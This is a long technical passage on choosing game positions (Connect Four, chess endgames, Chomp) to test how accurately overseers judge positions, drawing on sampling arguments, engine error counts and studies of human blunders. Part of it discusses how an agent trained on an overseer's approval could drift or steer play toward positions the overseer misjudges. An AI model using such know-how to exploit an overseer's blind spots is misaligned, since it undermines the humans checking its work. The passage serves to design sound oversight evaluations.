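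Random play can't produce this pattern. A random game passes through one position at each ply until it ends, so if the experimenter keeps every position, no ply can contribute more positions than the ply before it. Positions with at most 21 discs therefore make up at least 22/43 (51%) of the collection, compared with 0.6% of a uniform draw.

Many positions in a uniform draw are also useless as questions. In 42% of all positions, one player has already completed a line of four, so an overseer who can see the line knows the result without having to think ahead.

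The following table, calculated from Böck's counts, shows how this changes over the game. The last three columns cover only positions where nobody has completed a line.

| Discs on the board | Share of all positions | Line already completed | Player to move wins | Draw | Player to move loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.000004% | 1% | 68% | 8% | 24% |
| 16 | 0.009% | 10% | 72% | 3% | 25% |
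| 24 | 1.3% | 24% | 75% | 2% | 23% |
| 32 | 10.8% | 41% | 77% | 3% | 20% |
| 40 | 0.5% | 53% | 45% | 48% | 7% |

Over all unfinished positions, the player to move wins 74%, draws 5% and loses 22%. An overseer could score 74% by always predicting that the player to move will win. Asking about the first player instead doesn't prevent this. The first player wins only 50% of these positions, but the overseer can still count the discs to work out whose turn it is and name that player. The experimenter has to balance the values within each ply, or at least compare the overseer's score with 74%.

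Draws are a particular problem because they make up nearly half of the unfinished positions with 40 discs but only 2% of those with 24. If the experimenter balances wins, draws and losses over the whole game but not within each ply, an overseer can do better than chance by guessing "draw" whenever the board is nearly full.

The same counts show that a uniform draw includes many positions reached through bad play. The first player wins Connect Four with perfect play, so a position that is not a win for the first player can arise only after that player has blundered. Half of the unfinished positions are not wins for the first player. Many of the rest must also involve blunders, since a player can lose a winning position and regain it when the opponent errs.

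### Testing every position of an endgame

Chess endgames provide the largest tests of this kind, because their tables list the result of every position. In *On the Road to Perfection?* (2021), Haque, Wei and Müller used endgames to test Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that learns by playing against itself. They gave the program every position from nine endgames with three or four pieces, including the kings, in which its choice of move could change the result, and counted its blunders.

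The program can take a move directly from its neural network or search through possible continuations first. In the table, "with search" means 400 simulations, each extending the search along a promising line.

| Endgame (with kings) | Positions | Mistakes without search | Mistakes with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn, queen or rook against bare king | 54,031 | 5 | 0 |
| Queen against queen | 2,055,004 | 3,075 | 36 |
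| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 4,011 | 46 |
| Rook against rook | 2,429,734 | 252 | 0 |
| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 20,884 | 423 |
| Pawn against queen | 4,320,585 | 6,132 | 13 |
| Pawn against rook | 5,514,997 | 13,227 | 196 |
| **All** | **20,687,264** | **47,586** | **714** |

These figures are for a strong version of the network. A version from shortly after training began made about 2.06 million mistakes without search, or one in ten positions, and 171,949 with search.

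The researchers tested every position, so they could find errors that a sample would almost certainly have missed. With search, the strong version erred on about one position in 29,000. A random sample of 1,500 positions would have had about a 5% chance of containing any of its mistakes. Human overseers and weak models will err much more often, so a sample of that size can measure their average accuracy well enough, but it is much less useful for comparing two very good overseers.

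The averages also obscured a higher error rate on draws in queen against rook. The side with the queen usually wins this endgame, and only 3.4% of the positions that Haque and colleagues tested were draws. Without search, the strong network made a mistake on 2.01% of those draws but on only 0.15% of the wins. A uniform sample of 1,500 positions from this endgame would contain about 51 draws, and the network would make a mistake on one of them on average. With 400 simulations, the error rate on the draws fell to 0.03%.

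Haque and colleagues saw something similar within other endgames, where the network without search erred most on rare kinds of position. They suggested checking how often these positions had appeared in its training, but had not done so. If a learned overseer has the same weakness, a uniform random sample will contain few of the positions where it is least reliable.

In the thesis, Haque also tested the strong network on the 1% sample from queen and rook against queen. Without search, it erred on 1.9% of the positions where a mistake was possible, eight times the rate for the four-piece endgames. The rate was again higher for draws (5.2%) than for wins (1.1%). A very low error rate in small endgames may therefore be weak evidence of how often the network errs in positions with more pieces.

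### Two engines and a change of weights

In 2023 Sadmine and colleagues extended the work to Stockfish, a chess program that combines a much smaller neural network with a different kind of search. They compared the program, mostly without using search, with a version of Leela Chess Zero. Drawn queen-against-rook positions were hard for both networks. Stockfish's chose a losing move in 9.6% of them and Leela's in 4.6%.

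Across all the endgames in the study, Leela's network made fewer mistakes than Stockfish's, 227,695 compared with 282,145. Leela's made mistakes in 1.32% of won positions and 1.07% of drawn ones, while Stockfish's made them in 1.47% and 1.67%.

However, this total doesn't weight all positions equally. Sadmine and colleagues used every position from the three- and four-piece endgames but only 1% of those from the five-piece endgames, which had too many to test in full. Leela did better in most of the four-piece endgames, while Stockfish made slightly fewer mistakes in the five-piece sample (135,164 against 140,263). Counting each five-piece position a hundred times corrects for the sampling and gives Stockfish about 3% fewer mistakes overall.

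Both rankings are correct, but only the second estimates the result of a uniform draw from all the endgames together. An experimenter who pools several random samples has to weight each by the number of positions it represents. Otherwise, each endgame's effect on the pooled result depends on how many of its positions the experimenter chose to test.

The study also found mistakes that a test made up only of positions experts consider difficult would probably have missed. Stockfish's network made 2,388 mistakes in positions where White has a queen and a rook against a single pawn and can force a win. In 87% of them, Black's pawn was under attack. Sadmine and colleagues point out that human players usually take such a pawn, which leaves the opponent with only a king.

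### What random positions do to human expertise

Random positions may remove much of the advantage that experience gives human overseers. The classic evidence is about memory. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), William Chase and Herbert Simon showed a master, a good amateur and a beginner chess positions for five seconds each and asked them to rebuild each one. When the positions came from real games, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur about eight and the beginner about four. When the pieces stood on random squares, all three remembered only a few, and the master did no better than the others.

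Chase and Simon concluded that years of play had taught the master to recognise familiar groups of pieces, which they called *chunks*, and to remember each group as a single item. In their view, the master's memory for individual pieces was not unusually good. A random arrangement contains few chunks.

Three participants were too few to detect a small difference. In 1996 Fernand Gobet and Simon reviewed later experiments in which people saw random positions for three to ten seconds. Strong players usually remembered somewhat more than weak ones, but the gap was much smaller than with positions from games. Gobet and Simon explained this in the same terms, saying that a few familiar patterns turn up even in a random arrangement and that strong players recognise more of them because they know more patterns.

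Judging who is winning differs from remembering a position because an overseer with several minutes and the board in view can calculate. Strong players are generally better at calculating too, but players also rely on familiar patterns to decide which moves to calculate, so experts' advantage over novices is probably smaller on random positions than on positions from real games. An experimenter who used random positions to decide whether to hire experts as overseers might wrongly conclude that expertise was hardly worth paying for.

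How much this matters may depend on how the positions are generated. The memory experiments placed chess pieces on random squares, which destroys nearly all of a position's structure. Random play preserves some of it, especially in the first few moves. In Connect Four, discs still stack from the bottom and players still alternate, so even a uniformly drawn board resembles one from a real game more than a scrambled chess position does. Nobody seems to have tested whether Connect Four experts lose their advantage on such boards.

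### When to use random positions

The main argument for a uniform draw is that the resulting accuracy estimates the share of all reachable positions that the overseer judges correctly, and the usual formulas give the margin of error. Accuracy on positions from games is harder to interpret, because the probability of each position depends on who was playing.

A uniform draw also doesn't depend on any agent, so two laboratories with different agents can test their overseers on the same distribution, and neither needs a new test when a stronger agent arrives. A test built from one agent's games may miss the positions the next agent tends to reach. A language model is also less likely to have memorised randomly drawn positions, since most positions in a large game have never occurred in recorded play. Researchers use random chess positions to look for memorisation for the same reason.

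However, an average over all positions gives most of its weight to positions that nobody needs an overseer to judge. These include finished games, late Connect Four boards where both players have made several mistakes, and endgames such as queen and rook against a pawn, where the result is usually obvious. An overseer that does well on these can have a high average even if it misjudges most of the positions a capable agent would reach.

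The experimenter can easily correct some of this by excluding finished games, fixing the number of discs and balancing the game values, all without involving a player. Sampling separately at each ply also keeps the probabilities known, so the experimenter can still calculate what a fully uniform draw would have given. Positions from random play need similar care, because most come early in the game and the probability of each is harder to work out.

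But these corrections don't make the positions plausible. With twelve discs on the board, a uniform draw would land in Takizawa's certified region only about once in 475 tries. That region contains the positions reached when at least one player has always made the solver's selected move. Some positions outside it also come from good play, but most probably don't. To test an overseer mainly on positions that competent players reach, the experimenter has to let competent players choose the moves.

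## Positions from self-play and other recorded play

Once players choose the moves, the test depends on who is playing. A player's *policy* is the probability $\pi(m \mid p)$ that it plays move $m$ in position $p$. In a game like Connect Four, where no position can recur, the probability that a game passes through $p$ is

$$\Pr_\pi(p) = \sum_{\text{sequences leading to } p} \; \prod_i \pi(m_i \mid p_i).$$

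This is the formula for random play with the policy's probabilities in place of $1/b_i$. If an experimenter records every position from many games and draws from the collection, each position turns up in proportion to this probability, which gives the policy's *visit distribution*. When two different players play each other, each player's probabilities apply on its own turns, so changing the opponent also changes the distribution.

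### Whose play

Counting-to-21 is small enough to work out exactly. Take again the overseer who recognises only five as a losing pile and therefore misjudges 10, 15 and 20. The table gives this overseer's accuracy on all the positions from games between four kinds of player. (The perfect players take tokens at random when every move loses.)

| Who plays both sides | Share of positions with 10, 15 or 20 tokens | Overseer's accuracy |
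|---|---|---|
| Players who move at random | 12% | 88% |
| Players who know only that five is a losing pile | 13% | 87% |
| Perfect players who make a random move one time in five | 30% | 70% |
| Perfect players | 33% | 67% |

Perfect players leave the opponent a multiple of five whenever they can, so this overseer misjudges a third of the positions in their games. Players who share the overseer's misconception have no reason to leave 10, 15 or 20, and they reach those piles only slightly more often than random movers do.

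The third row is an example of *ε-optimal play*, in which a solver plays against itself but makes a random move a fraction ε of the time. Without the random moves, the first player would win every game of Connect Four, so every position collected would be a win for that player, and an overseer who always named the first player would score 100%. Even a small ε changes this. With ε at 0.1, only 12% of games that reach 20 plies do so without a random move, although some random moves do no harm.

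Random slips don't resemble real mistakes, however. A weak program or a person errs more in some positions than in others, so their errors lead to different parts of the game than random slips do. An experimenter can get such positions from recorded human games, which exist in huge numbers for chess. Human experts can also use familiar patterns to judge these positions, which they can't do with scrambled boards. But beginners and masters reach different positions, so the experimenter has to decide whose games to include. Strong players also tend to resign lost games, so their games contain few positions from the final stage of a win. Public games may also have been in a language model's training data.

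### Temperature and starting positions

Most work on self-play builds on AlphaZero, DeepMind's method for learning board games without human examples. A neural network suggests moves and estimates values, a search explores the continuations, and the network then learns from the search and from the results of the games. If the search has examined move $m$ a total of $N(m)$ times, the program plays it with probability

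$$\pi(m) = \frac{N(m)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{m'} N(m')^{1/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ is the *temperature*. Suppose the search has examined three moves 300, 200 and 100 times. At a temperature of 1, the program plays them 50%, 33% and 17% of the time. At 0.3, it plays them 78%, 20% and 2% of the time. AlphaZero.jl's *Training a Connect Four Agent*, the tutorial for an open-source version of the method, uses a temperature of 1 for the first twenty moves of each training game and then lowers it gradually to 0.3.

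These settings limit which positions the games reach. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (Trudeau and Bowling, 2023) points out that the original AlphaZero method starts every game from the initial position, samples moves only near the beginning, and then always plays the most-examined move. Many games end before they get deep into the game tree, and those that get there show little variety. More randomness would reach more positions but weaken the players. The same trade-off applies to a test set, because an agent recorded at a high temperature plays worse than it would in use.

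One can instead vary where games start. Trudeau and Bowling's method, Go-Exploit, starts some training games from an archive of earlier positions and the rest from the initial position. In one version, the archive holds positions that occurred in games. In another, it holds positions reached during the search, whether or not they were played. Both versions helped the program learn from fewer examples in Connect Four and 9×9 Go. Positions from the search could also be useful for testing overseers, because an adviser may defend a move by describing how play would continue, and the overseer then has to judge positions that the game may never reach.

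*Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) describes a different scheme, proposed by Björnsson in 2023, that starts training near the end of the game and gradually moves the starting point back towards the beginning. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) began about half of the training games with a few random legal moves and the other half from archived positions where promising alternatives remained unexplored. An experimenter who builds a test this way should leave out positions from the random openings, because the agent didn't choose the moves that led to them.

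Resignation also affects the sample. Braun's program resigned clearly lost games to save computing time, but it played some of them to the end to check how often resigning would have been a mistake. Games that stop early contribute no lopsided positions, so an overseer tested on the remaining positions sees closer contests than an agent playing to the end would produce.

### Repeated and correlated positions

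Two players who always choose the same move in a given position will play the same game every time. If that game lasts 36 plies, a hundred repetitions yield 3,600 positions after the start, but only 36 distinct ones. AlphaZero.jl measures this *redundancy* as $1 - u/n$, where $n$ is the number of positions encountered and $u$ is the number of distinct ones, both excluding the initial position. In this example, redundancy is 99%. To reduce redundancy in its test matches, AlphaZero.jl gives all players a small temperature and sometimes flips the board left to right.

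Some repetition is unavoidable early in the game. A thousand games of Connect Four contain 3,000 positions with one, two or three discs on the board, but only 294 different ones are possible. At least 90% of the 3,000 are therefore repeats, however varied the players are.

Deleting duplicate positions changes what the test measures, because a position that occurs in half of all games would then count as much as one that occurs once. To estimate how often an overseer would be right over the course of play, the experimenter should ask about each position once and weight the answer by the number of times the position occurred. In Connect Four, mirror images always have the same value, so the experimenter should count them as the same position.

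Near-duplicates are harder to spot. Braun mixes training examples from many games because adjacent positions in a game are highly correlated. In a test, the answers are correlated too, because the game value for the first player stays the same until somebody blunders. An overseer who sees the positions in order can therefore often be right by repeating the previous answer. An overseer who misunderstands one feature of a board will also probably misjudge the next five positions. Thirty-six positions from one game therefore give much less information about the overseer than thirty-six from different games.

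Taking one position from each game removes this correlation but introduces a smaller problem, because it underrepresents positions from long games. Suppose half of the games last 10 plies and half last 40. The long games supply 80% of the positions in the full collection but only 50% of the sample. Choosing games with probability proportional to their length restores the original proportions.

### Two test sets for Connect Four

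Unusually, Boige and colleagues tested the same networks on positions from two sources. They collected 1,500 Connect Four positions from random play and another 1,500 from ε-optimal play. They describe the second set as more concentrated on positions likely to arise in actual play, but they don't give the value of ε.

To balance the sets, they used six groups taken from test sets by Pascal Pons, who also wrote their solver.

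| Moves played | Fewer than 14 remaining | 14 to 28 remaining | 28 or more remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 14 | Easy opening | Medium opening | Hard opening |
| 14 to 28 | Easy midgame | Medium midgame | – |
| 28 or more | Easy endgame | – | – |

Three cells are empty because the board has only 42 squares. A position with 20 discs can't be 28 moves from the end.

After balancing, neither set has the visit distribution of the play it came from. Balancing also removes one of the biggest differences between the two sources, which is that random games contain few late positions. Any remaining difference between the sets reflects the kinds of position within each group more than the stage of the game.

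On each set, Boige and colleagues measured the average error of the value estimates (*value error*) and the value a player loses by its choice of move (*regret*). Leaving aside a small discount for distant results, regret is $V(p) + V(p \cdot m)$, which is 0 for a value-preserving move, 1 for turning a win into a draw and 2 for turning a win into a loss. A network can have a large value error but low regret. For example, one that overestimates every position by the same amount still picks the best moves.

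The study compared AlphaZero with approximate value iteration (AVI), a simpler method that trains a network on the best value it can find one move ahead. On the set from random play, AVI had the lower value error, and its regret was close to that of the best AlphaZero versions. Across the six groups, its errors were lower than AlphaZero's or competitive with them. The study plots separate learning curves for the two sets but gives no figures for the gap between them. It is therefore better evidence for the ranking of the methods than for any estimate of how much the source of positions matters.

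In a match where AVI looked one move ahead and AlphaZero ran 512 search simulations per move, AlphaZero won narrowly, by 0.09 on a scale where winning every game scores 1. AVI's network had the more accurate values but lost to AlphaZero, which searched more, so an agent's playing strength is a poor guide to how well it would do as an overseer.

An agent's average error depends on the mix of position groups in the test. AlphaZero.jl's agent made few mistakes that a player could have detected by looking 14 or fewer moves ahead, but it was still imperfect at long-term decisions and openings. Adding more easy endgames to the test would lower its average error.

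### An agent's own games and random starts

Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, report a similar comparison. They trained AlphaZero on Connect Four and Chomp and checked its moves against exact solvers in two settings. In one, the program played 60 complete games against itself, 20 from each of three training runs. In the other, it chose a move in each of a few dozen positions reached by random legal moves.

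In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square on a rectangular grid and removing it and everything below and to the right. Whoever takes the top-left square loses. Kong and colleagues could score only positions that the player to move could win, since every move in a lost position is equally bad. For Connect Four, they used a solver that also counts the moves to the end of the game, so a move that won more slowly than necessary counted as wrong.

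They also trained two variants. One learned partly from the solver's best moves. The other, used only for Chomp, took the last few positions as input, as well as the current one.

| Game | Version | Best move in own games | Best move after random starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | Standard | 78.5% of 2,165 | 58.9% of 56 |
| Connect Four | Solver-assisted | 84.9% of 2,153 | 76.8% of 56 |
| Chomp, 9×10 | Standard | 60.9% of 800 | 50.0% of 34 |
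| Chomp, 9×10 | With recent positions | 48.3% of 563 | 17.6% of 34 |
| Chomp, 9×10 | Solver-assisted | 94.8% of 1,123 | 100% of 34 |
| Chomp, 10×11 | Standard | 47.4% of 1,021 | 40.0% of 35 |
| Chomp, 10×11 | With recent positions | 46.3% of 685 | 28.6% of 35 |
| Chomp, 10×11 | Solver-assisted | 100% of 793 | 82.9% of 35 |

In seven of the eight rows, the program did better in its own games than from random starts, but the random-start samples are very small. For standard Connect Four, the margin of error on 58.9% is about ±13 percentage points, and the rate varied between runs with a standard deviation of 15 points. The 20-point gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The gaps for standard Chomp, 11 and 7 points, could easily be chance. The one reversal could also easily be chance, since a player who finds the best move 94.8% of the time has a 16% chance of getting 34 in a row right.

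The perfect score in the last row is based on 793 scored moves, all made by the first player, who never gave the second player a winning position. The games therefore don't show whether the program could exploit a mistake as second player. After random starts, the same program missed the best move in six of 35 positions. Kong and colleagues suggest that near-perfect play during training left it brittle in positions that perfect play may never reach.

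Familiarity could explain the gap in Connect Four, but so could the mix of positions. Complete games include many late, easy positions, and the random starts may have included fewer. Kong and colleagues print one of the standard program's games in full, with the solver's best moves at each turn. In 10 of the game's 39 positions, every legal move counted as correct, either because all the open columns were equally good or because only one was left. The program scored 31 out of 39 (79%) on the whole game but 21 out of 29 (72%) on the positions where a mistake was possible. All eight mistakes came in the first 22 moves.

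The games also show why the experimenter shouldn't use recorded results as labels. In 814 of the 2,165 Connect Four positions, the player to move would lose against perfect play. That player still won from 117 of them (14%), because the opponent was the same imperfect program. An overseer who judged those 117 positions correctly would be marked wrong under those labels. Lost positions made up 38% of the positions from these games, well above the 22% in a uniform draw from unfinished positions, so the score an overseer would get by guessing also depends on where the positions come from.

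### Positions a player has rarely seen

Noughts and crosses is small enough to test the role of familiarity directly. In *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023) trained AlphaZero on the game until it played optimally against a perfect opponent. They then compared its value estimates with the true values in every legal position. The estimates were often wrong, and the error was largest in positions the program had rarely or never visited in training. In some positions, its network chose the winning move while predicting a loss.

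Grupen and colleagues also trained a version that started its games from random legal positions and so visited all of them, including the rare ones, many times. It made none of the largest errors, which the standard program made in about 4% of positions. Lack of practice therefore explains those errors better than the difficulty of the positions does.

The problem did not show in the program's perfect results, because the search corrected the network's errors during play and the games seldom reached the neglected positions. An overseer trained on an agent's games could likewise be accurate on new games by that agent but much less accurate on other positions, and a test built from the agent's games would not detect this. A human overseer may depend less on having seen similar positions, because people learn general principles from rules and explanations as well as from examples.

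### Separating the overseer from the agent

Suppose one laboratory tests its overseer on games by agent $A$, and another tests a different overseer on games by agent $B$. Write $\mathrm{Acc}_A(O)$ for the accuracy of overseer $O$ on positions from $A$'s games. The difference between the two published scores is

$$\mathrm{Acc}_A(O_1) - \mathrm{Acc}_B(O_2) = \big[\mathrm{Acc}_A(O_1) - \mathrm{Acc}_A(O_2)\big] + \big[\mathrm{Acc}_A(O_2) - \mathrm{Acc}_B(O_2)\big].$$

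The first bracket compares the overseers on the same positions, and the second compares the positions for the same overseer. The two scores alone are not enough to determine how much each bracket contributes.

In Counting-to-21, the second bracket can outweigh the first. Let $O_1$ know that both 5 and 10 are losing piles, and let $O_2$ know only about 5. If $A$ plays perfectly, $O_1$ scores 77.8% on $A$'s games. If $B$ shares $O_2$'s misconception, $O_2$ scores 87.3% on $B$'s games, which puts the worse overseer 9.5 points ahead. On $A$'s games, $O_2$ would have scored 11.1 points lower than $O_1$, so the change of positions raises $O_2$'s score by 20.6 points.

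The same thing happens when one overseer supervises a series of stronger and stronger agents. $O_2$'s score falls from 87% with the weak agent to 67% with the perfect one. The agents in this example haven't said anything, so the fall isn't evidence that stronger agents are better at misleading the overseer, though it could be mistaken for that. This overseer would still be wrong more often when watching a perfect player, so someone who wants to predict errors in use should report the fall, but someone studying persuasion has to remove it.

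Scores for players have the same flaw. In *SPIN-Bench*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models play Connect Four against a solver and counted how often each model's move was among the solver's top three. The rates ranged from 69.6% to 87.0%, although every model lost all its games. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.0%, while the larger o1 scored 83.1%. These models are old, but the flaw is in how they were scored. Each model's moves helped determine which positions it faced, so o1-mini may have chosen better moves or reached easier positions.

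The experimenter can avoid the problem with a common pool, made by recording games by every agent under the same settings and taking an equal number of positions from each. Every overseer then judges the whole pool. If the overseers have advisers, every agent gives a recommendation on every position, including those from other agents' games, so that the advice varies with the agent while the positions stay the same. Boige and colleagues did the equivalent by scoring all their networks on fixed sets and, for matches, by playing both sides of each of 406 openings.

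Scores still depend on which agents' games are in the pool, so adding a weak agent will raise or lower everyone's score. Reporting accuracy separately for each agent's games shows this effect and takes no extra work. A pool also puts agents in positions they would never have reached themselves, where their advice may be unusually poor. If so, overseers can do better than simply deferring to the agent more easily than they would in actual use.

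### Does recorded play match actual use?

The best reason to test an overseer on an agent's recorded games is that they contain the positions the overseer will have to judge. If the agent keeps playing as it did in those games, the overseer's accuracy on them is an unbiased estimate of its future accuracy.

That condition may fail because training can change which positions an agent reaches. An agent that learns from an overseer's approval receives more of it in positions where the overseer mistakes bad moves for good ones. Training can therefore push the agent towards those positions, even without anything like a plan to deceive. Games recorded before this shift may contain too few of them.

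Grupen and colleagues had a trained AlphaZero play 100,000 games of Connect Four against itself but forced it to make the moves it rated least promising. The games reached 52,768 different endgame positions whose values its network badly misjudged. The team collected only misjudged positions, so this count doesn't give an error rate, but it does show that many such positions lay a few unusual moves away from normal play.

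Forcing the worst move doesn't suit an agent that also has to win, but such an agent can often steer the game without giving anything up. In eight of the 39 positions in the game that Kong and colleagues print, the player to move had at least two open columns and could choose any of them without giving anything up. An agent that is already losing has even more freedom if only the result matters. In Counting-to-21, the perfect player doesn't need to steer, because the best moves happen to lead to positions the overseer misjudges.

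The weight of this objection depends on the agent. If the agent has finished training and has nothing to gain from the overseer's mistakes, its own recent games are the best test available. If it is still training, the experimenter can record new games at intervals and check whether the overseer's accuracy falls. Neither approach works for an agent that doesn't exist yet or one that behaves differently after the test. For those agents, the experimenter needs a way to choose positions that doesn't depend on whether anyone has played them.

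## Positions that are hard by a measure taken from the game

An experimenter may want to test overseers on hard positions or on a range of difficulty. In a solved game, the experimenter can estimate how hard a position is before any overseer sees it, using the game value after each legal move and, for some measures, the distance to the end of the game.

### Five measures and one position

*Complexity and Choice* (Salant and Spenkuch, 2021) shows a chess endgame position with the result of every move. White has 23 legal moves, of which 3 win, 10 draw and 10 lose. The position is therefore a win for White, and the 20 moves that draw or lose are blunders. White's fastest win takes 19 plies if Black holds out as long as possible.

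Anderson and colleagues call the share of legal moves that are blunders the *blunder potential*:

$$\beta(P) = \frac{b(P)}{n(P)} = \frac{20}{23} \approx 0.87.$$

A player who moved at random would blunder 87% of the time here.

| Measure | Definition | This position | Positions it can't grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunder potential | Share of legal moves that are blunders | 0.87 | Lost positions (always 0) |
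| Value-preserving moves | Number of legal moves that are not blunders | 3 | Lost positions (every move counts) |
| Distance to the end | Plies to the result if the winner hurries and the loser delays | 19 | Draws |
| Decision depth | For a win, the distance; for a draw, the longest distance after a losing move | 19 | Lost positions, and draws with no losing move |
| Search disagreement | Search depth from which the program's answer is right and stays right | Depends on the program | None, in principle |

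The position is probably easier than its blunder potential of 0.87 suggests, because the fastest win starts with the queen capturing a rook, and most players would consider that move first. Blunder potential is based on the number of good moves and doesn't measure how easy they are to find.

Search disagreement needs more care than the other measures. A program given only the rules finds a forced win as soon as it searches far enough to reach the end of the game, so for wins and losses the measure gives the same information as the distance to the end. It adds something only if the program also estimates the value of unfinished positions. If the program does this by counting pieces, for example, the measure picks out positions where the side with more pieces isn't winning. A program with different estimates would pick out different positions, so the measure then depends on the program as well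 as the game.

*Automatic Generation of Alternative Starting Positions for Simple Traditional Board Games* (2014) graded positions by how hard they are for players who search to a fixed depth. On a 5×5 Connect Four board, it found some that were hard even at depth three. In noughts and crosses, it found none that were hard beyond depth one. Hard positions were so rare that generating positions at random was ineffective.

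### Which positions people get wrong

Anderson and colleagues tested how well difficulty predicts human error. They used about 200 million amateur games from the Free Internet Chess Server, in which each player had three minutes for the whole game, and about one million tournament games between the world's strongest players. They identified blunders in positions with at most six pieces using endgame tables, which gave them 24.6 million usable decisions by amateurs and 880,000 by tournament players.

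The blunder rate rose smoothly with blunder potential in both groups. A simple model fits the curves well. It assumes that a player is $c$ times as likely to choose any given sound move as any given blunder, which makes the blunder rate

$$\gamma_c(P) = \frac{b(P)}{c\,(n(P) - b(P)) + b(P)}.$$

The best fit was $c \approx 15$ for the amateurs and $c \approx 100$ for the tournament players. For a typical position with 3 sound moves and 20 blunders, the model predicts a blunder rate of $20/65 = 31\%$ for amateurs and $20/320 = 6\%$ for tournament players.

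Differences between positions often affected the blunder rate more than large differences in skill did. Among amateurs, raising the blunder potential by 0.2 increased the blunder rate more than lowering the player's rating by 600 points, a gap at which the stronger player almost always wins. Players rated 2700, among the best in the world, blundered more often at a blunder potential of 0.9 than players rated 1200 did at 0.3.

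Blunder rates barely changed with remaining time while players had more than about ten seconds left for the game. Below that, the rates rose, and with almost no time left they were close to 11% at every skill level. Players also blundered more often on moves they had thought about for longer. They blundered on over 8% of moves that took more than three seconds, compared with 4% of moves played almost instantly, probably because players spend longer on decisions they find hard.

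To compare the three influences directly, the team trained decision trees to predict whether a player would blunder. The test contained equal numbers of blunders and sound moves.

| Information given to the model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None (guessing) | 50% |
| Time left | 53% |
| Both players' ratings | 55% |
| Blunder potential | 73% |
| All difficulty features | 75% |
| Difficulty, ratings and time | 75% |

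The full set of difficulty features also describes the opponent's options after a blunder and after a sound move. Those features helped most when the team compared positions with the same number of legal moves and the same number of blunders. In those comparisons, predictions using the features were correct 70% of the time on average, and adding ratings and time raised this to only 71%.

This is strong evidence that blunder potential predicts the moves people choose, but part of the link is automatic, because even someone who knows nothing about chess will blunder more often when more of the available moves are blunders. An overseer asked who is winning doesn't choose a move, so blunder potential may predict their errors much less well.

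A feature predicts well if it varies a lot within the sample, and blunder potential varied over almost its whole range, so the table also doesn't show that the choice of overseer matters little. When the team kept the position fixed, using 25 common ones, ratings alone predicted 62% of the outcomes correctly. The fitted values of 15 and 100 also imply a large difference between amateurs and masters on any one position.

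Calculated difficulty seems to work better than opinion. In an online quiz, 720 people saw pairs of positions and were asked which one White had blundered in. They were right 69% of the time, and the model was right 79% of the time. An experimenter would probably get a more accurate ranking from the endgame tables than from asking chess players to nominate hard positions.

### Positions where stronger players do worse

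Some positions occurred thousands of times in the amateur games, so Anderson and colleagues could measure how the blunder rate in a single position changed with players' ratings. In several of the most common positions the rate hardly changed as rating increased, and in several others it rose, although the team had expected stronger players to blunder less often in every position. They call the positions where it rose *skill-anomalous*.

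These errors were not deliberate sacrifices for a later advantage, because in the anomalous positions the team shows, the player to move could already force a win and the worst possible result was a draw. Haste doesn't explain the errors either, because the pattern remained when the team looked only at players who had at least ten seconds left and had spent longer than usual on the move.

The team compares the pattern to how children first say "spoke", then learn the past-tense rule and say "speaked", and later return to "spoke". Stronger players may similarly have learned a principle that is usually right but fails in these positions. The data contained too few very strong players to show whether they recover.

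If a test contained many of these positions, a better player could get a lower score, and choosing a different level on a single scale of difficulty would not fix that. Such positions are probably a small minority, since higher-rated players blundered less often at every level of blunder potential.

Blunder rates also varied with the moves that led to a position, even though those moves almost never affect its value. The team compared blunder rates in the same position after the two most common preceding moves. The rates differed by at least five percentage points in more than 10% of frequent positions, and by at least 20 in more than 1%. The preceding move may draw a player's attention to the wrong part of the board, or it may indicate whether the player has understood the game so far. An overseer who sees only the board may therefore make different mistakes from one who has followed the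 game.

### Distance to mate and judging a move

Salant and Spenkuch (2021) tested difficulty on a larger scale, analysing about 227 million endgame decisions by 237,000 experienced players on the chess site Lichess. Every position had at most six pieces and offered the player at least one winning move and at least one blunder.

Players blundered about 6% of the time overall. The rate was only about 3% when they could force mate within 15 plies, but more than 20% when the shortest win took over 60 plies. Positions with distant wins also tend to have fewer winning moves, which could also explain the higher blunder rate. After the researchers controlled for the numbers of winning, drawing and losing moves, the blunder rate changed little up to a distance of about 20 plies and then rose steeply.

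Players were more likely to choose drawing moves by mistake than losing ones. Replacing a losing move with a drawing move raised the blunder rate by 0.84 percentage points, or 14% of its average, even though blunder potential stayed the same. Players with chess titles did consistently better than untitled players only when the shortest win was more than about 25 plies away, so a test made of short wins might show no difference between a master and an experienced amateur.

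Recorded moves are still indirect evidence of judgment. A player who sees two wins may choose the shorter one to finish sooner, without misjudging the other. In a later version of the work, *Complexity and Satisficing* (2024), Salant and Spenkuch therefore asked 3,966 online chess players to judge moves instead of choosing them. In each of 25 rounds, a player saw an endgame with one move highlighted and had between 5 and 45 seconds to say whether it won, drew or lost. Players knew that the three answers were equally likely, and each correct answer earned a raffle ticket.

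This task is very close to an overseer's, except that there is no adviser. The answers were wrong 37% of the time, compared with 67% for guessing. The error rate was 31% for winning and losing moves, which implies about 49% for drawing moves.

The error rate rose by 0.62 percentage points for each extra ply to mate. Over the experiment's range of 0 to 50 plies, that adds up to 31 points. The effect was stronger, at 1.07 points per ply, when the researchers compared different moves by the same piece in the same position, so differences in the pieces on the board don't fully explain it. They also tested *width*, the number of replies available to the opponent. A typical difference in width changed the error rate by 2 points, compared with 9 for a typical difference in distance to mate.

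Distance to mate thus predicts average accuracy well over many positions, but it explained less than 4% of the variation in whether a single answer was right (such figures are usually low for right-or-wrong outcomes). It also can't grade draws, and people misjudged drawing moves most. A test that relies on distance alone would leave out the positions where overseers may need the most checking.

### Does depth predict an engine's errors?

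Haque and colleagues graded endgames by decision depth in their tests of Leela Chess Zero. For queen against rook, they plotted the error rate at each depth, with and without search.

Without search, the network made mistakes at both shallow and deep decision depths. With 400 simulations per move, it made none at shallow depths. It still made some at greater depths, but their rate did not rise steadily with depth. For this program, then, decision depth separated the positions that search reliably got right from those where it could still fail, but did not rank the harder positions by difficulty.

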